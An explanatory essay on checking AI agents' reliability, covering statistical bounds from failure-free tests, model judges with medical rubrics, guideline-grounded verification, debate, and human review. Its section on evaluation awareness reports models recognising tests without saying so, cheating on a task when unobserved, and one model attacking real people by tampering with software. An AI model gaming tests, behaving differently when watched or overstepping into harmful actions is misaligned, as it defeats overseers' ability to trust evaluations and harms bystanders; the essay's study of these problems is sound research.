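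Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss some of these doubts themselves in *New Paper*. They note that a straight-line projection of the trend they found in February would bring agents to perfect reliability in three years. They don't expect this, because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be about as hard as the last.

### Recovery and rare, severe failures

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity. An agent that does minor harm (severity 0.25) on 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that does serious harm (severity 1) on 1% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster.

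Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, add recoverability, or whether people can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure. For example, a wrong refund matters much less if the shop catches it before the money leaves. Possible measures include the average time to detect a fault, the average time to repair it, and the success rate of attempts to undo it. They also count abstaining as a success when an agent lacks support for a conclusion.

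Pan and colleagues expect most agent failures to be harmless and a few to be catastrophic. Suppose the shop's agent makes a £5 mistake on 1% of requests, and on one request in 100,000 it leaks customer data, which costs £100,000. The small mistakes cost an average of 5p per request and the leaks cost £1, so leaks account for 95% of the expected loss. Yet a test with 1,000 requests has only a 1% chance of including a leak.

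Records from real use can reveal rarer failures, but estimating a failure rate also requires knowing how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues analysed California's reports of test cars leaving self-driving mode between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had 224 such events and Zoox had 58, but Zoox drove so much less that its rate per mile was seven times as high. An apparent fall of about 2% a month in Waymo's rate was indistinguishable from chance after a correction for the events being more unevenly distributed than independent failures would be. For AI agents, the equivalent of mileage is the number of tool calls or hours of work, which public collections of incidents seldom include.

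### What a run without failures establishes

If the shop's agent handled all 200 requests correctly, the standard error formula would give zero, as if the agent could never fail. A better method is to ask which failure rates would make such a result unlikely. If each independent task fails with probability $q$, the chance of no failures in $n$ tasks is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $q$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

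$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-q) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $q$, $\ln(1-q)$ is close to $-q$, so the bound is about $3/n$, which is called the rule of three. For 200 requests without a failure, it gives 1.5%, because an agent with a higher failure rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tasks needed without a failure | Time at 10,000 tasks a day |
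|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 43 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 820 years |

Rabanser and colleagues think that agents working alone where the stakes are high need a success rate between 99.9% and 99.999%. Testing can establish such a rate, but the upper figure would require 300,000 tasks, which would cost $150,000 at 50 cents each, and someone would have to check every result correctly.

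Aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is too strict to verify by testing. By the rule of three, verifying it would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 340 years. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli used this kind of calculation to argue that nobody can measure the reliability of life-critical software by testing it.

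Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking how far a clean record should raise confidence. Suppose all failure rates $\lambda$ seem equally plausible at first, and the system then runs for $T$ hours without failing. Its chance of surviving another $T$ hours is

$$\int_0^\infty T e^{-\lambda T}\, e^{-\lambda T}\, d\lambda = \frac{1}{2}$$

A year of testing without failure therefore justifies only even odds of another year without failure. Anyone who is confident after that year that the system will run for a billion hours without failure must have got nearly all of that confidence from something other than the test. The system may well be that safe, but a year of testing is too short to show it.

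Combining separate systems does not avoid the problem. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 tasks and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same task once in 100 million. But Butler and Finelli pointed out that independence is an assumption, and checking it by ruling out a higher rate of joint failure takes about 300 million tasks. The assumption is especially doubtful for AI models, which tend to fail on the same problems.

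Testers can use fewer trials when they know which conditions are dangerous. Pan and colleagues recommend accelerated testing, which deliberately creates those conditions, for example with corrupted memory, misleading web pages or broken tools. Suppose the shop's payment service times out on one request in 1,000. If testers force a timeout on 150 requests and the agent handles them all, its failure rate during timeouts is below about 2%, so timeouts cause failures on fewer than one request in 50,000. Random testing would need 150,000 requests to establish the same limit. The result doesn't cover dangers that the testers didn't think of, and it depends on knowing how often timeouts happen.

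### When old evidence stops applying

All these calculations assume that future tasks come from the same population as the tested ones. Suppose the agent has handled 3,000 requests without a failure, and 30 of them involved foreign currency. The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1% for all requests, but about 10% for foreign-currency requests alone. If the shop expands abroad and these become half of all requests, the overall failure rate could be as high as 5% and still be consistent with the test results. The calculations also assume that the agent behaves in use as it did under test, which is uncertain for models that can recognise when they are being tested.

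Replacing the model weakens the evidence further, because the 3,000 successes came from the old one. The new model may be better on average and still fail on requests that the old one always handled. Pan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to changes in prompts, tools, policies and the documents an agent consults. They recommend recording each change, retesting whatever it affects, and comparing failure rates before and after.

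That comparison takes a lot of data when failures are rare. The shop would need about 47,000 requests with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that an update has halved a failure rate of one in 1,000. A developer who updates the model every few weeks may not collect that many before the next change.

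## Checking open-ended behaviour

Counting failures requires deciding which results are failures. A short program can check whether a list is sorted, and a database lookup can show whether a refund was issued. For medical advice or a housing policy, people may disagree about what counts as a failure, or may not learn whether it failed until years later.

### Four ways a task can be open-ended

People call such tasks open-ended, but the word covers four difficulties, and a task can have any one of them without the others.

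- **Many acceptable answers.** Two good translations of a letter may hardly share a sentence, so a test that stores one expected answer would reject good work. A checker can still test what all acceptable answers have in common.
- **Unlimited situations.** People can ask an assistant about anything, and a new situation may need a rule that nobody has written. An endless supply of inputs doesn't cause this by itself. Matrix multiplication has one too, but a single rule covers every case.
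- **Late or hidden consequences.** A forecast of London's total rainfall in 2040 has one right answer, but nobody can check it before the end of 2040. Other consequences happen out of sight, for example when a leaked file reaches someone who never mentions it.
- **Unwritten intentions.** The coding agent that sped up a database by no longer storing the data broke a requirement that no test covered.

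Each difficulty needs its own remedy. Asking users more questions can reveal intentions they haven't written down, but it won't make the rainfall figures arrive sooner.

Medical advice has all four. Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks an AI assistant what to take for a sore knee. Taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding, so a doctor might suggest paracetamol instead, up to a daily limit.

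| Part of the advice | What a check can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of drug | Whether a database lists a dangerous interaction | Whether the record includes everything the patient takes |
| Dose | Whether it is below the limit for this patient | Whether the patient will keep to it |
| Questions asked | Whether the assistant asked about bleeding, injury and fever | Whether another question mattered more for this patient |
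| Explanation | Whether most readers would find it clear | Whether this patient understood it |
| Result | Whether the pain has eased a week later | Whether it would have eased anyway, and whether harm will appear later |
| Aim | Whether the advice fits what the patient asked for | Wishes the patient did not mention |

An ordinary program can check the drug and the dose, much as a gate enforces the shop's refund rule. The questions and the explanation need a checker that understands language, and checking the result requires a follow-up call.

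### How a model judge applies a rubric

A model judge is an AI model that checks qualities no program can test directly. Developers often give it a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points for each. A short one for the warfarin question might be:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Warns against taking ibuprofen with warfarin | 5 |
| Asks about signs of bleeding | 4 |
| Suggests a safer painkiller, with a dose limit | 3 |
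| Uses plain language | 1 |

The check then works as follows:

1. Doctors write the criteria and set the points.
2. The test harness sends the judge the conversation and one criterion, and asks whether the assistant's answer meets it.
3. The judge replies yes or no. The harness can also read the probabilities that the model assigns to the two words, which gives a graded score.
4. A program adds up the points, divides by the maximum of 13 and compares the result with a pass mark.
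5. Doctors grade a sample of the same answers, and the developers compare the doctors' verdicts with the judge's.

Suppose the pass mark is 60%. An answer that meets every criterion except the ibuprofen warning scores 8 out of 13, or 62%, and passes, even though following it could put the patient in hospital. Making the warning compulsory solves this problem, but someone has to notice the problem first.

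A rubric replaces one vague question with several narrower ones and lets people see why an answer failed. Like a formal specification, it covers only what its writers thought of. An answer that meets all four criteria but buries the required information among forty other warnings would get full marks, even though few patients could use it.

Judges also have biases. When they compare two answers, they often favour the first one, and they tend to favour longer answers and text from their own model. Developers can test for the first two biases by swapping the order of the answers or padding one with sentences that add nothing. If the verdict changes, the judge was influenced by order or length rather than quality.

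Developers need to know separately how many good answers and how many bad answers a judge accepts, because its overall agreement with experts can be misleading. If doctors accept 90 of 100 answers, a judge that accepts all 100 agrees with them 90% of the time but catches none of the 10 they rejected. Disagreement between experts also limits how closely a judge can match them. If two doctors agree on 75% of answers, a judge that replies only yes or no can match them at most 87.5% of the time on average, because it must contradict one of them whenever they differ.

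### Judging against clinical guidelines

In many high-stakes professions, experts have already written down how to reach a decision. Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, tested whether such documents make a model judge more reliable. They used hospital records from the MIMIC-IV dataset and covered three diseases. An AI agent looked at a patient's history, examination, laboratory results and scans, then named a diagnosis. The checking system, GLEAN, estimates the probability that the diagnosis is right:

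1. It retrieves clinical guidelines for the diagnosis the agent gave.
2. For each step of the agent's work, a model judge rates from 0 to 1 how well the step fits each guideline.
3. A program converts each rating $s$ into log-odds, $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, and adds them up, giving later steps more weight.
4. A small statistical model converts the total into a probability. Researchers fit this model on cases where they know whether the diagnosis was right.
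5. If the result is too uncertain, the system consults more guidelines and compares the diagnosis with rival ones.

Suppose the four steps for one patient get ratings of 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, because the examination did not show the fever and tenderness that the guideline describes. Without the extra weight for later steps, the total is

$$1.39 - 0.85 + 0.85 + 2.20 \approx 3.6$$

If 78% of past diagnoses with total log-odds near 3.6 were right, the system should report 78%, even though log-odds of 3.6 convert to a probability of 97%. The two figures can differ because a judge's ratings are not true probabilities, and several of them may repeat the same mistake.

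On 5,000 partial records of agents' work, a judge without guidelines gave similar totals to right and wrong diagnoses, with no statistically significant difference. With guidelines, its scores clearly separated the two groups. The model's general medical knowledge was therefore a poor substitute for the written standard, which suggests that simply asking a model whether advice "looks good" may be unreliable.

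Zhang, Seedat and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.94 for the complete system, so a randomly chosen right diagnosis scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one more than 94% of the time. The Brier score was below 0.10, whereas an agent that is right 56% of the time and always reports 56% confidence would score about 0.25. When the agent made several attempts at each case and GLEAN picked one, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 77.5%. Clinicians in a separate study also judged the system useful in practice.

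These results concern a part of medicine where the hospital record contains a right answer. They don't show that a judge can assess advice whose effects appear years later or that depends on a patient's wishes. Because guidelines describe typical cases, a correct diagnosis of an unusual patient may score low. The final probability is reliable only to the extent that later patients resemble the labelled cases.

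### Evidence files

Most requirements have no professional guideline behind them. Niko Matsakis, a programmer at Amazon, gives the example of a rule that every relevant form must display a warning prominently. No formula defines "prominent", and a model's opinion may be wrong. In *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (2026), Matsakis proposes letting an agent judge prominence and requiring it to leave a record that a program can partly check.

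The agent writes an evidence file for each requirement, listing the inputs it relied on, such as the code for the form and its tests, and explaining its reasoning in plain language. Each time someone changes the code, an automatic check confirms that the file exists and that the recorded inputs are accurate. Matsakis built a small tool, Habeas Codicem, to try this. In it, developers can also label a function or a test as belonging to a requirement, and the agent must then include it in the evidence.

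If a developer moves the warning to the bottom of the form, the recorded code no longer matches and the check fails. The agent then has to reconsider whether the warning is prominent. But if the agent wrongly decided at first that small grey text was prominent, the check passes as long as the code stays the same. The program can detect missing or outdated evidence, but it can't assess the agent's reasoning.

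Other agents can reread the rationale later, even if the code hasn't changed. Matsakis expects these reviews to find mistakes that earlier ones missed, and calls the effect a correctness ratchet. But reviews can also reduce correctness, because a reviewer can replace a good judgement with a bad one. As in Dastidar's model of repairs, they help only if they fix more than they break.

The method also suits requirements that someone could formalise but probably won't. Matsakis notes that proofs take tokens and time, and that developers won't bother with one if the effort outweighs the harm of the mistake it would prevent. Early in a project, a loosely worded requirement can be more useful than a precise one, because seeing where it fails helps developers refine it.

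### Is checking easier than generating?

Jason Wei (2025) argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that the relative ease of checking over generating also determines what AI will learn to do. Under his "verifier's law", the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will eventually do every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

In reinforcement learning, a reliable check that runs quickly on many attempts gives the model more to learn from. Wei lists five conditions for such a check. Finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 smaller ones of equal size, one of Wei's examples, meets all five. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly guesses and checks, worked on this problem.

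| Condition | Packing hexagons | Advising the patient |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on what a good solution is | Yes | On the drug interaction, but less on how much risk to accept |
| A check takes seconds | Yes | For the dose, but not for recovery |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | With programs and model judges, but not with doctors |
| The result closely tracks quality | Yes | Only as far as the rubric and judge do |
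| Solutions are easy to rank | Yes, by size | Only roughly |

The recent computer-checked proofs fit Wei's prediction about tasks that are solvable and easy to verify. Wei's own evidence is weaker. Wei points out that AI has solved most popular benchmarks and that nearly all of them are easy to verify, but also says that benchmarks that are hard to verify struggle to become popular. AI's success on popular benchmarks is therefore little evidence of how it does on tasks that are hard to verify.

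John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that checking is not, in general, easier than generating. For example, it is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but Turing proved that no program can decide for every program whether it halts.

Wentworth assumes that the checker must cope with whatever it receives. Critics replied that people who delegate work can require evidence along with the answer and send back anything too hard to check. Suppose the task is to find a number that is the product of exactly two primes. The generator can multiply two large primes instantly, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover 300-digit primes from their product in a practical time. If the generator also supplies the two primes, the checker can quickly multiply them and test that each is prime. Certifying algorithms and proof checkers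 use the same approach.

A checker that refuses unclear cases will reject some good answers, which is often acceptable. Similarly, an engineer who can't tell whether a bridge design just meets the load limit can ask for a stronger design, though it may cost more than necessary.

Asking a generator for evidence works less well when it claims that something is absent. A generator can show that a program has a security flaw by supplying an input that triggers it, but showing that the program has none requires an argument that covers every input. Repeatedly asking a model to find a flaw and then fixing it doesn't provide that argument, because the process stops when the model finds nothing more, whether or not flaws remain. For software, a formal proof can sometimes provide it, but nobody has a formal statement of "this advice will not harm this patient" to prove.

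Wentworth also stressed the problem of adversaries. A generator under pressure to pass can search for answers that seem clear but are wrong, which would fool the person as well as the checker. People would seldom notice these answers, so the small number of reports is weak evidence that they are rare.

Wei and Wentworth disagree less than their slogans suggest. Wei gives examples where checking is as much work as generating, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, and others where it is far more work. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits most people would take years. Wei also notes that writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests in advance can make checking easier.

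One of Wei's examples, that any layperson can quickly check whether a website like Instagram works properly, is less convincing. A layperson can see that photos load, but not that the site exposes private messages or will lose its data when a disk fails. A system that accepts work after checking only the visible parts will miss such faults.

### Splitting the task and arguing both sides

A task that nobody can check as a whole may still contain parts that someone can check. *rethinking verifiability* suggests that an agent could create checks for these parts while it works. For the patient, it could separately confirm the list of medicines, each interaction and the daily dose. Each check is simple, and a failed check shows where to look for the error.

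The parts also have to fit together. The interaction check might use the medicines in the hospital record while the dose calculation uses those the patient mentioned. Each part could pass its own test even though the advice overlooks a drug that appears in only one list. The plans in VReAct's pilot failed in much the same way. Splitting a task helps most when someone has also specified how the results must fit together.

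In another proposal, one model defends the advice, a second looks for a reason to reject it, and a person or a third model decides between them. The judge then has to decide whether a particular objection is right, which is often easier than deciding whether anything is wrong with the advice.

How much a debate adds depends on both the critic and the judge. Suppose the critic finds the real flaw in 70% of bad advice, and the judge recognises the flaw 90% of the time. The debate then catches 63% of bad advice and lets 37% through. Suppose a clever but mistaken objection also makes the judge reject 10% of good advice. If 80% of the advice was good to begin with, the acceptance formula gives

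$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.37} \approx 0.91$$

So 91% of accepted advice would be good. That is a real improvement, but a much weaker assurance than a proof checker provides. The result also depends on the judge recognising the better argument rather than the more persuasive one. If both models are wrong about warfarin in the same way, neither argument will contain the objection the judge needs.

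### Models that recognise a test

Even a perfect judge can assess only what a model does while it is being checked. Developers test models before release on the assumption that they will behave much the same afterwards. That assumption is doubtful if a model can recognise a test, an ability called evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that is both evaluation-aware and capable of deception could look harmless in evaluations and behave differently in use.

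Current models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the same figure.

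The 96% figure does not show that the model was sure it was in a test, or that its suspicion changed its behaviour. Nor does it show that the model can tell tests from real use, which depends on how often it has the same suspicion in real use. A rate of 90% there would mean the suspicion hardly separates the two, while a rate of 5% would mean it separates them very well.

The figure weakens the evidence from good behaviour in tests. If a model completes 1,000 test runs without doing anything harmful, its rate of harmful behaviour is probably below 0.3%, by the rule of three. But if suspicion might have changed its behaviour, only the 40 or so runs without any suspicion show how it behaves when it is unsuspecting, and the rate in that case is only shown to be probably below 7.5%.

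Even in some of those 40 runs, the model may have recognised the test without writing it down. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 72% and 11% for the previous model. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research found so much awareness in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

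Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

Evidence on how awareness of being evaluated changes behaviour is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared safety evaluations with similar situations in real use. In both, agents working on long tasks came across a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the evaluations, the opposite of what one would expect if they behaved well only when observed. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing.

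Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective raised its success rate substantially, and a wrong objective lowered it. For example, a model that thinks the test measures persistence might treat a restriction as a puzzle to solve.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task with a deliberate opportunity to cheat. Adding a line that said the task belonged to a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour" cut cheating from 34% to 7% of runs for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The work took a couple of days and tested the line in a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. They don't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added line also hints at what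 the benchmark measures.

Developers could settle more of this by publishing how awareness affects behaviour as well as how often it occurs. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's account of Mythos 5.2. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic found that in 43% of audit transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. This measure is stricter than AISI's because it requires a link to behaviour. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

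Bad behaviour in a test is harder to dismiss as evidence than good behaviour. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task by tampering with software they might install. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model concludes in its reasoning that the situation is a simulation.

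Some remedies lie outside the test. Developers can compare test results with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, but this works only where someone can judge what happened, which is hard when consequences are late or hidden. Apollo Research asks for outside evaluators to have access to a model's internals, so that they can look for awareness that the model doesn't write down and run tests that alter that awareness.

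### Four choices when the check is not good enough

Developers who can't check an output well enough can still limit the damage from a wrong one. They can narrow the task, make actions reversible, let the system abstain, or send the decision to a person.

**Narrowing the task** lets developers write rules for most of what will happen. The medical service could answer only questions about doses of common painkillers. Patients with other questions would get no help, and the service would need a reliable way to recognise these patients. This is harder than it sounds, because a patient who asks about a painkiller and mentions black stools may be bleeding internally and need urgent care more than a dose.

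**Making actions reversible** allows people to correct mistakes that they notice in time. The service could hold a prescription for a few hours before sending it to the pharmacy. This would delay correct prescriptions too, and it helps only if someone checks the prescription during those hours. Nobody can undo a dose the patient has already taken. Runtime limits can block only those irreversible actions that a rule can describe.

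**Abstaining** prevents some wrong answers but also withholds some right ones. Suppose the assistant would answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and it abstains on the 250 with the lowest confidence, 80 of which it would have got wrong. It then gives 730 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 90% to 97%. But 170 patients lose advice that would have been right, and some of them may take ibuprofen anyway.

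**Sending the decision to a person** brings in judgement about things that nobody wrote down, and it costs time and money. Let $c$ be the probability that the answer is right, $L$ the average cost of a wrong answer, $H$ the cost of a review, and $r$ the share of wrong answers that the reviewer catches. If the reviewer never spoils a right answer, a review is worth its cost when

$$(1-c)\,r\,L > H$$

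If $H$ = £10, $L$ = £200 and the doctor catches every error, the service should send an answer to the doctor whenever $c$ is below 95%. If the doctor catches only 80% of errors, reviews are worth less, so the threshold falls to about 94%.

Now suppose a wrong answer costs £20,000 on average. Even with a perfect reviewer, the service could skip a review only when $c$ is above 99.95%, or fewer than one error in 2,000. By the rule of three, establishing such a rate takes about 6,000 consecutive correct answers, all from cases like the ones in question. Until the service has that record, a doctor should see every answer.

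A doctor who sees hundreds of answers a day, nearly all of them correct, may start approving them without reading closely. The service's operators can measure this by adding some answers they know are wrong and counting how many the doctor catches, as long as they remove the planted answers before any reach a patient.
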